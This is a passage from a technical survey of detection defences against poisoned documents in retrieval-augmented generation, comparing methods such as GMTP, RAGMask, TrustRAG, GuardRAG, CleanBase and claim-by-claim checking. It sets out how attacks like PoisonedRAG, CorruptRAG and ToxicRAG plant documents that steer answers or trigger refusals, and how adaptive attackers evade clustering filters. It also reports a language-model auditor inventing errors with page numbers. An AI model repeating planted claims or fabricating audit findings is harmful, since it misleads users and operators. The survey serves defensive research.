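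On Natural Questions, relevant documents had an average P-score of about 29%, which would put the threshold near 3%. Poisoned documents averaged 0.03% or less, and the gap was wide for all three attacks that Kim and colleagues tested. When the retriever was DPR, a widely used open model, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the retrieved poisoned documents on all three datasets. This includes documents from Adversarial Decoding, which perplexity had failed to detect. Their tokens sounded natural to a reader, but BERT still assigned them very low probabilities in their positions. With ColBERT, a retriever that compares question and document token by token, GMTP removed 95.7% of the PoisonedRAG documents and all of those from the other two attacks.

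With PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 3.5%. The two other attacks, Phantom and Adversarial Decoding, use documents that the retriever fetches when a question contains a trigger word, which was "iPhone" in this test. These documents contain an instruction to refuse to answer. Kim and colleagues wrote only five such documents for the trigger, compared with 1,000 for PoisonedRAG, so the perfect scores on these attacks come from a much less varied sample.

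GMTP also removes some legitimate documents. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on retrieval with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the retriever ranks relevant documents near the top. On MS-MARCO with no poisoned documents, nDCG was 0.171 without a defence and between 0.114 and 0.132 with GMTP, a loss of 23% to 33%. The perplexity filter caused no comparable loss. On Natural Questions, GMTP's effect ranged from a small loss to a small gain.

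All three attacks insert tokens chosen to attract the retriever. Kim and colleagues did not test GMTP on false information or biased news written without such tokens, but they say it may struggle with text of this kind. They add that an attacker can't be sure the retriever will fetch it. But in the PoisonedRAG tests on Natural Questions, such texts still changed most of the answers.

GMTP would probably let D4 through. The tokens that get it retrieved are likely to be "Arden", "Bridge" and "opened", which fit the text. BERT may give 1957 a low probability, but it would give 1931 in D1 an equally low one.

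### RAGMask and RAGPart

Pathmanathan and colleagues also use the retriever, but their two methods change how it ranks documents without labeling any as poisoned. RAGMask first fetches more documents than the generator needs, for example 20 instead of 10. It splits each document into short segments of m tokens, masks one segment at a time and recomputes the document's similarity to the question. If masking a segment lowers the similarity by δ or more, RAGMask deletes that segment. It then ranks the shortened documents again and passes the best ones to the generator.

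Suppose an attacker has inserted the Arden Bridge question into a page about gardening, and the page has a similarity of 0.80. Masking the inserted question lowers the score to 0.35. With δ = 0.10, RAGMask deletes the question, and the page drops out of the results. In D4, every sentence is about the bridge, so masking any one segment might lower the score by only 0.03, and RAGMask would leave the document unchanged. But if a legitimate county history had a single sentence about the bridge, RAGMask could delete that sentence, because masking it would lower the score most.

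Pathmanathan and colleagues tested documents like the gardening page. For each of 512 questions, they chose three random, irrelevant documents and used the attack to make them retrievable. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of these documents reached the results, whatever the generator then answered, so their success rates aren't comparable with those for PoisonedRAG. RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the success rate for all four kinds of poison in the table above, including the two that perplexity missed. Paraphrasing the documents failed on those two. RAGMask harmed ordinary retrieval less than RAGPart, but it needs many more runs of the retriever. With 20 documents of 300 tokens and segments of five tokens, it computes 1,200 extra embeddings for every question.

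RAGPart does its heaviest computation in advance. It splits each document into N fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings for every possible combination of k fragments. Each combination produces its own ranking, and the documents that appear in the most rankings are retrieved. The idea is that averaging preserves the meaning of a clean document, whose fragments have similar embeddings, but weakens the effect of a poisoned fragment by mixing it with unrelated ones.

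Five fragments can be combined three at a time in ten ways, and each combination produces one ranking. If two fragments are poisoned, nine combinations contain at least one of them, but only three contain both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that the attack works only on combinations with at least two poisoned fragments. Under that assumption, the poisoned document can rank high enough to be retrieved in only three of the ten rankings, so the vote excludes it. If three fragments are poisoned, seven combinations contain two or more, and the guarantee no longer holds.

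Neither method can stop a false statement about the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that names Berlin as the capital of France. They argue that no defence at the retrieval stage can classify such a document as poison, because retrievers are trained only to match texts by subject. They are right about the retriever, but a defender can also use a language model that can correctly name France's capital to check the document before it reaches the generator.

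### Distance from known clean documents

An operator with a trusted set of documents can measure how far a new document's embedding lies from theirs. Unlike clustering, which compares the retrieved documents with one another, this needs only the new document and the trusted set. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the directions in which clean embeddings normally vary.

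Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and clean documents had a variance of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. A document two units from the average along the first dimension would have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, which is unremarkable. A document two units away along the second would have 2²/0.25 = 16, although its ordinary distance from the average is the same.

For a document with embedding X, the score is

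s(X) = (X − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (X − μ), with Σ_β = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I.

Here μ is the average embedding of the clean set and S is its covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. d is the number of dimensions, Tr(S) is the sum of the variances and I is the identity matrix. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a small clean set gives an unstable estimate of S. The second term in Σ_β stabilizes the estimate by mixing in an equal variance for every direction, and β (between 0 and 1) controls how much. The detector flags any document that scores higher than 95% of the clean set.

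Xian and colleagues developed the method against documents made by attaching harmful text to a medical question, which keeps them close to the question in the embedding space. Genuine medical passages are farther from the questions they answer, at an average angle of about 70 degrees with the Contriever retriever, so the poisoned documents stand out. They describe detection as near-perfect in almost every combination of medical collection, retriever and question set, and report that the method filtered out over 95% of PoisonedRAG documents.

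The threshold implies a false-positive rate of about 5%, even if new clean documents resemble the trusted ones exactly. In a collection of two million, the size of their sample from the medical database PubMed, the detector would flag about 100,000 clean documents. If errors are independent, about 23% of clean five-document sets would contain at least one false positive.

The operator also needs clean documents for the questions it wants to protect, so the method suits a hospital with standard queries better than a general search engine. The method might mistake an FAQ page that opens with the user's question for a poisoned document. But if an attacker changes 1931 to 1957 in a long report, the embedding should hardly move, so the altered report would score much like the original.

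### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can check whether a document looks false or manipulated. Unlike the other methods, it can use general knowledge about the world. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best ones, on equal numbers of clean and poisoned biomedical documents.

The model caught every document from GCG and DIGA, two attacks whose text is visibly unnatural, and 86% from CorpusPoisoning, a similar attack. It caught only 28% of the documents with planted instructions, although other researchers report near-complete detection of these. It caught almost none of the documents in readable prose: 2.6% from MIRAGE, the attack that Chen and colleagues introduce, 1.1% from the question version of PoisonedRAG, and 0.6% from the PARADOX attack.

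The model never flagged a clean document, so it was working at a very strict operating point. A prompt that asked for a graded score might have caught more poisoned documents, with some false alarms. Newer models may also do better, but these figures don't show how much.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rank documents from seven attacks by fluency and coherence, without telling it which attack produced each one. On a scale where 7 is the most fluent, MIRAGE's average rank on the three datasets was between 5.5 and 5.8 when it targeted a single fact. PoisonedRAG's was between 5.1 and 5.8, and GCG's was below 2. The model compared poisoned documents only with each other, so the ranking shows which attacks produce the most fluent text but can't show whether a judge would suspect those documents beside clean ones.

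*When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that began as university coursework, tested whether a model could find errors planted in real academic papers. The researchers put three errors in each paper: a misspelling, a claim with its direction reversed (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro links to the papers and asked it to report the errors.

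| Test | Papers | Planted errors | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper at a time | 2 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| Small batches | 10 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| Large batches | 48 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

Across the first two tests, which Parekh and colleagues call the completed evaluations, the model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 misspellings. They conclude that it misses plausible errors most often. Their conclusion is believable and fits the GPT-4o mini results, but these counts are too small to establish it. Even if the model were equally good at finding absurd phrases and reversed claims, a gap of three or more would appear about 40% of the time. Eight of the 12 absurd phrases were also the same one, "dolphin choir", so they are hardly independent tests.

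The drop in the third test is far too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Batch size alone can't easily explain it, because the large batches held eight papers each, only one more than a small batch in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. Parekh and colleagues point out that the model had to fetch every paper through a link, and it may have failed to open many of them. They ran each test once, with one model.

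The model's false reports matter more to a defender than its failure to find the errors. It reported absurd phrases that appear in none of the papers, including "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", with page numbers and explanations. An operator who acted on such a report would wrongly flag clean documents. A simple precaution is to require the model to quote the suspect passage, then use ordinary software to check that the document contains it. This catches invented quotations but not real sentences that the model wrongly labels false.

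A finding that matches no planted error may still be right. In one paper the model reported six errors, none of them planted, and nobody checked whether they were genuine mistakes in the original paper. Parekh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most such unplanned findings turned out to be real errors. They also cite a test on 83 published papers with serious known errors, in which no model found more than 21.1% of those errors and at most 6.1% of the errors reported were correct. Both studies date from 2025, so current models may do better.

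### Which poison leaves a trace

The filters based on perplexity, key tokens and embeddings detect what an attacker did to get a document retrieved, but they don't test whether its statements are true. Tokens that the attacker found by search leave a strong trace, and GMTP detects them even when the attacker has made them sound natural. A question pasted into an irrelevant page leaves a weaker trace, which perplexity misses but RAGMask can remove. Detectors vary in how reliably they catch planted instructions.

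These filters are still worth running because they take little computation and block some poisoned documents. But passing them shows only that a document's text reads naturally, which is easy for an attacker to achieve. MIRAGE documents had about the same perplexity as clean ones, and when they targeted a single fact, the retriever placed them in the top five for 76% to 100% of questions. Chen and colleagues achieved this without access to the retriever or advance knowledge of the users' questions.

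A single altered name or number in an otherwise accurate document leaves the faintest trace. Giri and colleagues' document scores detected none of these changes. A language model could detect one if it had learned the correct fact in training. It would have learned the capital of France, but probably not the year an obscure bridge opened. To judge a document like D4, the operator needs evidence from outside it.

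## Comparing the retrieved documents with one another

A detector can check a document by comparing it with the others in the retrieved set. The retriever has already converted every document into an embedding, so the comparison takes little compute and doesn't require running a language model. Researchers have built several such detectors. Most flag documents that are unusually alike, because an attacker who plants five texts for one question tends to produce five versions of the same text. One recent method makes the opposite assumption and flags documents that fit badly with their neighbours.

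### Likeness as a number

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Some detectors first scale every embedding to length 1 and then use the straight-line distance d. The two measures carry the same information, because d² = 2(1 − cos). A similarity of 0.92 is a distance of 0.40, and a similarity of 0.75 is a distance of about 0.71. A clustering algorithm then sorts the documents into groups whose members are close together.

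Suppose that, among the Arden Bridge documents, the similarity is 0.92 between D4 and D5, which report the same correction, and 0.80 between D1 and D2. It is 0.75 between any document that gives 1931 and any that gives 1957, and 0.70 between D3 and every other document.

| Document | Similarity to its closest neighbour | Average similarity to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| D1 (1931) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
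| D2 (1931) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| D3 (no year) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D4 (1957) | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| D5 (1957) | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Whichever year is correct, a detector that looks for close pairs picks D4 and D5, the poisoned documents, while one that looks for misfits ranks D3 as most suspicious, followed by D1 and D2, with the poisoned documents last.

### TrustRAG and the denser cluster

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses K-means to split the retrieved documents into two clusters. The algorithm places two centres among the documents' embeddings, assigns each document to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. TrustRAG then removes the cluster whose members are more similar to one another.

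The TrustRAG rule that Zhou and colleagues describe depends on a cluster's density, not its size, and their results fit that description. When four of the five documents were planted, the filter's F1 score was between 83 and 96 out of 100. (F1 is high only if a detector catches most of the poison and flags few clean documents.) A filter that removed the smaller cluster would have tended to throw out the one clean document. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) describe the rule differently in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, writing that TrustRAG assumes the poison forms a "separable minority cluster".

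K-means with two centres always produces two clusters, even if no document is poisoned. TrustRAG therefore has a safeguard based on ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. If the documents in the denser cluster share little wording, the filter keeps them. When none of the documents were poisoned, the filter still removed 12% to 33% of them, depending on the dataset and embedding model, compared with about half without the safeguard.

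With one planted document in five, the filter almost stops working. F1 fell to between 2.4 and 9.7, so the filter caught between 2% and 9% of the planted documents if the score pools all the questions. A single planted document has no other planted document to match, so Zhou and colleagues deliberately let it through to a second stage, in which a language model compares the documents with what it already knows. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the attack success rate against one planted document was 73% with no defence, 50% with the clustering stage alone and 9% with both stages. Most of the protection came from the language model's own knowledge, which would help little with the Arden Bridge.

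Zhou and colleagues also tested planted documents that varied in style and reasoning, and attack success stayed at 9% or below. They ran both stages together in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the clustering still worked.

### GuardRAG

A filter that always splits the retrieved documents into two clusters will often find a cluster that isn't there. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a three-stage method that sets the number of clusters based on the distances between documents.

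First, GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-duplicates, keeping the higher-ranked of any two with a similarity of at least 0.98. The extra documents make up for those that pruning removes. In a test with three planted documents, the system was 86% accurate when pruning started from ten documents and 60% accurate when it started from five.

Second, GuardRAG chooses a distance threshold for each question. It finds the distance δ from every document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and looks for the largest jump between two consecutive values. The threshold τ is the midpoint of that jump:

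τ = (δ₍ⱼ₎ + δ₍ⱼ₊₁₎) / 2.

Hierarchical clustering then starts with every document on its own and keeps merging the two closest groups until the next merge would exceed τ. If τ is above 0.702, GuardRAG sets it to zero, which leaves all the documents separate. Jiao and colleagues set this cap at 80% of 0.877, the average distance between clean documents for 300 other questions.

Third, GuardRAG scores every cluster C with at least three documents:

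S = cos(q, μ) × log(|C| + 1) × 1/(σ + ε).

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the centre of the cluster, |C| is the number of documents in it, σ is their average distance from the centre and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a large, tight cluster that closely matches the question. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score.

One example in the paper is a question about what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five planted texts give "World's Best Defender". The distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.32 to 0.36 for the planted texts and 0.61 to 0.95 for the clean ones. The largest jump is between 0.362 and 0.611, so τ is 0.486. The five planted texts form the only cluster, and GuardRAG removes them.

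In the Arden Bridge example, the largest jump lies between 0.40 and 0.63, so D4 and D5 would form a cluster. A cluster of two is too small to remove, so GuardRAG would keep all the documents.

### How often planted documents cluster

Jiao and colleagues checked their assumption on 900 cases, using 100 questions from each of three datasets under three attacks. The attacks were POISONCRAFT, which builds its texts around one fixed template, and the two versions of PoisonedRAG. In 896 cases, the planted documents were on average closer to one another than to the clean ones. In 862, all the planted documents the retriever fetched fell into a single cluster.

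These counts are strong evidence that current attacks produce groups of similar texts. They don't show that the groups contain only planted texts, since a cluster containing every retrieved document would also count among the 862. The error rates, measured with five planted documents per question, are a better guide to that.

| Attack | HotpotQA: missed / wrongly removed | Natural Questions: missed / wrongly removed | MS-MARCO: missed / wrongly removed |
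|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever | 0% / 3% | 0% / 6% | 5% / 10% |
| PoisonedRAG with access to the retriever | 1% / 1% | 2% / 2% | 13% / 8% |
| POISONCRAFT | 1% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 1% / 1% |

These are some of the best localization results for fluent poison, and they include the version of PoisonedRAG that perplexity filters probably miss. But the test conditions suit the method, because up to half of the ten documents were planted. GuardRAG also uses the score only to rank clusters, not to judge whether one is suspicious enough to remove. If a clean set contains one eligible cluster, GuardRAG removes it however low its score is.

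A weakness of deduplication is that it would reduce five identical planted texts to one, and a single text can't form a cluster. An operator who deduplicates should therefore keep a count of the merged copies.

Jiao and colleagues also tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One divided the five texts into two groups with different content, and GuardRAG still removed 99% of them. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, so the two groups were probably still similar enough to form a single cluster in nearly every case. The other attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to choose texts that were less concentrated. GuardRAG then missed 28% of the planted documents, and the attack success rate was 23%, compared with 77% without the defence.

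### Searching the whole collection

An operator can also look for suspicious groups before anyone asks a question. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, build a network in which every document in the collection is a point. They link each document to the ten others most similar to it, then calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities over half of these links. They keep only links whose similarity is above

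τ = μ + 2.5σ.

CleanBase then searches for cliques, groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and flags every document that belongs to a clique. Requiring every pair to be linked excludes chains, in which A resembles B and B resembles C but A and C have little in common.

An attacker who plants more texts is easier to catch this way. Suppose any two texts planted for the same question have a 90% chance of being linked, independently of the other pairs. Three texts form a clique only if all three pairs are linked, which happens 0.9³ = 73% of the time. With five texts, a given text can form a clique of three with any two of the other four, and the chance that it belongs to at least one rises to about 99%. If the attacker varies the texts enough to lower the chance of each link to 50%, these figures drop to 12.5% and 47%.

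Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six collections with nine attacks. On average, it missed 5.7% of PoisonedRAG's poisoned documents when the attacker had no access to the retriever, and 34.2% when the attacker did. It wrongly flagged about 1.9% of clean documents.

On Natural Questions, CleanBase wrongly flagged about 48,000 clean documents, or 1.8% of 2.68 million. It also caught about 450 of the 500 poisoned documents. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged documents was therefore poisoned, so a flag is weak evidence against any particular document.

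Jin and colleagues argue that the wrongly flagged documents are mostly redundant, and their results on ordinary questions support this. The retriever found a relevant document for 66.0% of these questions before cleaning and 65.7% after. They also wrote questions about documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. For these questions, the share of source documents retrieved fell from 93.8% to 85.0%. Another, much less selective detector had flagged most of those documents, so the loss must be considerably greater for the ones that CleanBase itself removed.

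TrustRAG did worse on both tests. The share of ordinary questions with a relevant document fell to 55.4%, and the share of source documents retrieved fell to 64.1%. This supports TrustRAG's own figures, which show that it removes many clean documents.

CleanBase's accuracy also depends on which embedding model the operator uses to measure similarity. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the poisoned documents that PoisonedRAG generated without access to the retriever when it used Contriever-msmarco, but 92.6% when it used ANCE, another common model. The false-positive rate was even lower with ANCE (0.6%) and gave no sign of the problem, so an operator can discover such a failure only by planting poisoned test documents.

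The two methods' results differ most on the PoisonedRAG attack when the attacker has access to the retriever. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the planted documents and GuardRAG missed 2%. The methods used different embedding models, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison group probably matters too, because GuardRAG needs the planted documents to stand out among only ten documents, while CleanBase needs them to be unusually similar to one another compared with the rest of Wikipedia, where many clean passages are near-copies.

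### GLAD and the documents that fit badly

Qazi and colleagues make the opposite assumption in their work on fact checking, where a classifier reads retrieved sentences and labels a claim. They argue that genuine evidence about a claim is consistent, while a planted sentence has to resemble the claim closely enough to be retrieved and yet contradict the surrounding evidence. Their method, Geometric-Lexical Adversarial Defense (GLAD), gives each of the 20 retrieved sentences two scores.

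The geometric score is 1 minus the sentence's average similarity to the others:

S_geo(eᵢ) = 1 − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} cos(vᵢ, vⱼ),

where vᵢ is the embedding of sentence eᵢ. The lexical score uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the other texts. GLAD sorts the sentences into three clusters by vocabulary and takes the largest as the legitimate one. The score is

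S_lex(eᵢ) = 0.6 × d(eᵢ, c*) + 0.4 × (1 − |C(eᵢ)|/k),

where d is the cosine distance to c*, the centre of the largest cluster, and |C(eᵢ)| is the size of the sentence's own cluster. A sentence therefore scores high if its vocabulary is unusual or its cluster is small. GLAD rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, averages them and discards the ten sentences with the highest result.

GLAD caught between 70% and 86% of the planted sentences. It always discards half of the sentences it receives, so removing ten sentences at random would catch 50%. The geometric score alone caught between 57% and 78%, and the low end of that range is little better than chance. The lexical score alone was harmful because it mostly removed genuine evidence, but it helped when combined with the geometric score, which surprised Qazi and colleagues.

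The fixed quota also determines the false-positive rate. If six of the 20 sentences are planted and GLAD catches 80% of them, it removes an average of 4.8 planted sentences and 5.2 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 37%. In a clean set the rate is always 50%. Qazi and colleagues report almost no loss of performance on clean collections, which is plausible because the classifier still receives ten sentences on the subject. But GLAD is closer to a reranker than to a detector, and an operator couldn't use it to show that a particular document is poisoned.

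The planted sentences were only in the evidence used to train the classifier, and the evidence retrieved for test claims was clean. The main benefit, recovery of 73% to 80% of the performance lost on the LIAR-RAW dataset, is therefore protection against a badly trained classifier. The results give little evidence about how GLAD would handle a planted document retrieved for a user's question. The attacker knew the retriever and the classifier, but knowledge of GLAD isn't part of the stated threat model, so the results don't cover an attacker who adapts to it.

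RAGDefender, an earlier method that groups documents by shared vocabulary and looks for suspicious similarity, caught 27% to 38% of the planted sentences in the same test. Its developers had reported a detection accuracy of 94%. Part of the drop may come from the measure, since accuracy usually also counts clean documents correctly left alone. The planted sentences were also less alike than those in the earlier evaluation, because Qazi and colleagues had a language model attack each claim with five different tactics, such as denying that evidence exists or citing a contrary authority.

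### How many planted documents it takes

Both assumptions can be right, but for different numbers of planted documents. Jiao and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG without retriever access on Natural Questions and measured an average distance of 0.376 between two planted documents, 0.683 between two clean ones and 0.724 between a planted and a clean one. These figures are enough to estimate how well each kind of document fits into a set of ten.

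| Planted documents among ten | Average distance from a planted document to the other nine | Average distance from a clean document to the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.724 | 0.687 |
| 2 | 0.686 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.647 | 0.697 |
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.706 |

A single planted document stands out from the rest, as GLAD assumes. With two, the difference almost disappears, and with three or more, the planted documents support one another so well that the clean ones stand out instead. A filter that used only GLAD's geometric score would then tend to remove the true evidence first. The calculation uses averages and treats every question alike, but the number of planted documents needed for this reversal will vary from one question to another.

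On MS-MARCO, the misfit assumption fails even when only one document is planted. The average distance was 0.599 between a planted and a clean document but 0.679 between two clean ones, so a lone planted document would fit into the set better than the clean documents do. This is probably because a document planted for one question stays on its subject, while the web pages retrieved for that question also cover other subjects.

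An operator can't choose the right rule for each question, because the choice depends on how many documents were planted, which is part of what the detector is supposed to find out. Running both rules would catch more poisoned documents but also flag the closest and the most isolated clean ones.

### One planted document

An attacker who plants a single document leaves no group to find. GuardRAG and CleanBase both require at least three similar documents, so they miss one or two planted documents at any threshold. Jin and colleagues confirmed that CleanBase gave no protection when the attacker planted at most two texts per question.

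The CleanBase paper argues that using fewer poisoned texts still weakens the attack. Without any defence, cutting PoisonedRAG from five texts to two lowered its success rate on FiQA from 42% to 29%. Making the texts less alike also reduced the attack's success. When attackers optimized the texts with full knowledge of CleanBase, it missed 96% of them, but the attack success rate on Natural Questions without a defence fell from 90% to 60%.

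The argument holds for PoisonedRAG, which relies on repetition, but is much weaker for attacks designed around one document. CorruptRAG, which plants a single text describing the old answer as outdated, still works on most questions with GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues limited every attack to one document per question. ToxicRAG succeeded most often on Natural Questions (86% to 91%) and least often on MS-MARCO (61% to 63%). The competing attacks included two versions of CorruptRAG, and the best of them was never more than 11 percentage points behind. These rates may be inflated because the collections were small and there were no defences. Even so, planting more than one document appears to help only modestly, and an attacker who plants only one avoids this kind of detector entirely.

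ToxicRAG also shows why a misfit detector may miss poisoned documents. Its poisoned text first acknowledges the accepted answer, then describes events that supposedly changed it and names several authorities that supposedly agree, so it shares much of its subject matter and vocabulary with the clean documents. Comparing documents cannot test this apparent agreement, because it is all within one document. If D4 were the only poisoned document about the Arden Bridge, it would probably fit in better than D3, which gives no year.

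### Clean documents that agree because they are right

Clean documents can also be near-copies. Newspapers print the same agency report, websites copy Wikipedia, and a company's manuals repeat the same paragraph. Such repetition is common for well-documented facts, so a detector that penalizes similarity can remove the documents containing the best-supported answer.

Jiao and colleagues tested this without any poison. On ordinary clean sets, GuardRAG removed 11.4% of the documents and the system was 90% accurate. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, deduplication caught most of them and accuracy stayed at 90%. When they added paraphrases instead, which were too different for deduplication to catch but similar enough to cluster, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the documents and accuracy fell to 72%.

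Clean documents that agree with one another can also end up in the same cluster as the poisoned ones. In another of the paper's examples, the question is which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five planted texts give Montgomery County, and four clean ones correctly give Lehigh County. All nine are short descriptions of the same small place, and the largest jump in the distances separates them from a tenth document, a page of apartment listings. The threshold is 0.697, just under the cap of 0.702. GuardRAG removes all nine descriptions and keeps the listings.

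The model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, so the example counts as a successful defence. The miss rate is 0%, but GuardRAG also removed four of the five clean documents, including all the evidence for the answer. A slightly higher threshold would have exceeded the cap, and GuardRAG would then have kept all ten documents, including the five planted ones.

Jiao and colleagues say that telling malicious coordination from legitimate agreement is still unsolved. If three websites repeated a genuine correction to the Arden Bridge's date in similar words, their pages would form the kind of cluster that GuardRAG removes.

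## Checking documents claim by claim

Judging a whole document is too coarse when an attacker copies a medicine leaflet and changes only one dose, from 5 mg to 50 mg. *Confundo* warns that attackers can embed poisoned text in documents that otherwise look harmless. Splitting documents into passages narrows the search, but a 100-word passage can still contain half a dozen statements. A detector that checks each claim separately can, if it works, point to the sentence with the wrong dose.

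### Finding the claims that conflict

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Split each document into claims that make sense on their own. "It opened that spring" has to become "The Arden Bridge opened in spring 1931". A language model normally does this.
2. Match claims from different documents that concern the same matter.
3. Test each matched pair with a natural language inference (NLI) model. This model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second (if the first is true, so is the second), that it contradicts the second, or that it does neither, which researchers call neutral.
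4. Decide which side of each contradiction to trust.

Five documents of 20 claims each produce 4,000 pairs of claims from different documents, nearly all of them about unrelated matters. Matching removes most of the unrelated pairs, but it depends on splitting the documents into claims carefully. One page might say that a bridge opened to trains in 1931 and another that it opened to cars in 1957. Both can be true, but if the splitting step drops "to trains" and "to cars", the resulting claims contradict each other.

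For the Arden Bridge, the check gives these results.

| Pair of claims | Verdict |
|---|---|
| D1 and D2: both say it opened in 1931 | Entailment |
| D4 and D5: both say it opened in 1957 | Entailment |
| D1 or D2 against D4 or D5 (four pairs) | Contradiction |
| D3's description against any opening year | Neutral, or never matched |

The operator now has four sentences to review instead of five documents. The check still doesn't show which sentences are false, because the same four contradictions would appear if 1931 were the planted year. D4 and D5 also claim that the earlier record was wrong. Verifying that claim would show which year is correct, but the checker has nothing to compare it with because D1 and D2 don't discuss their own accuracy.

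### How often models notice a conflict

*ECON* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tested the third step on pairs of passages written by a language model. In some tests, the two passages supported different answers to a question. In others, the researchers changed an existing passage as little as possible so that it supported another answer, imitating an attacker who pollutes a real page. A further test used passages with four facts each and varied how many conflicted. Every pair in the table conflicts, so the figures are the percentage of conflicts found.

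| Detector | Two independent passages | Altered passage and its original | Altered passage and a different one | One of four facts conflicts | Three of four facts conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 71.9 | 70.6 | 97.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 74.0 | 80.0 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 99.0 |
| Large NLI model, strict rule | 67.2 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 54.4 | 97.1 |
| Large NLI model, lenient rule | 90.4 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 71.9 | 100.0 |
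| AlignScore-large | 84.4 | 63.1 | 82.2 | 27.6 | 90.2 |

The strict rule reports a conflict only if contradiction is the most probable of the three verdicts. The lenient rule reports one whenever contradiction is more probable than entailment. If the model gives 0.35 to contradiction, 0.45 to neutral and 0.20 to entailment, the lenient rule reports a conflict and the strict rule doesn't. The lenient rule also raises more false alarms. On short passages in the main test, 86.0% of the conflicts it reported were real, compared with 96.8% for the strict rule.

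When the original was available for comparison, most of these detectors found the conflict more easily if the text had been minimally altered, because the changed detail was the only difference. AlignScore, which checks whether one text supports the facts in another, did much worse on these pairs. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the way it splits texts and scores the pieces. Splitting therefore helps only if the scores aren't later combined in a way that lets three matching sentences hide a fourth that conflicts.

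Conflicts over a single altered fact are the hardest in the table and matter most here. GPT-4 missed 29% of them when it compared whole passages. Comparing claims separately should help because each comparison then contains only one fact, but ECON didn't test that. ECON did find that a smaller NLI model did worse on longer text, detecting 82% of conflicts between single sentences but 55% of those between paragraphs under the lenient rule.

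These results date from 2024, and current language models probably miss fewer conflicts. False alarms could still be a problem because a claim-level check makes many comparisons. If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of compatible pairs and a question produces 40 matched pairs, it will raise at least one false alarm on about 55% of clean questions, assuming independent errors.

Finding a conflict also doesn't mean a model will handle it well. Cheng and colleagues gave 120 conflicting pairs to two models and asked them to answer the question. Claude 3 Sonnet chose one side without a reasonable explanation 24% of the time, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so 38% of the time. Both did this more often when they already believed one of the answers.

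### Letting the model see only audited claims

*Cordon-MAS*, a system described in a preprint by Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), is designed to use claim checking as a defence. They start from the observation that a model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false answer. When they told a model to look for contradictions between the documents and ignore suspicious information, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. They report that the model endorsed planted claims even after pointing out the contradictions in its written reasoning.

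Their system therefore keeps the documents away from the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four components, each run by a language model in the main tests.

- The extractor is the only component that reads the documents. It reduces them to claim cards, which record an entity, a relation, an object and the source. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes Coltsfoot, supports, sleep.
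- The auditor compares the cards and rejects those with a high risk score.
- The gate judges whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, insufficient or in conflict.
- The synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

The cards remove persuasive wording and any instructions hidden in a document. They may also remove a legitimate qualification, such as an archivist's reason for correcting a date.

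The auditor calculates the risk of a claim c as

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c)),

and rejects the claim if R is above 0.65. S is the share of claims about the same entity, from other documents, that agree with c. I measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves c out. The formula is meant to catch a claim that has little support but a large effect.

For the Arden Bridge, the formula's result depends heavily on the number of planted documents. The table covers the case where the auditor compares only claims about the opening year and I can be at most 1.

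| Documents giving 1931 | Documents giving 1957 | Highest possible risk of a 1931 claim | Highest possible risk of a 1957 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

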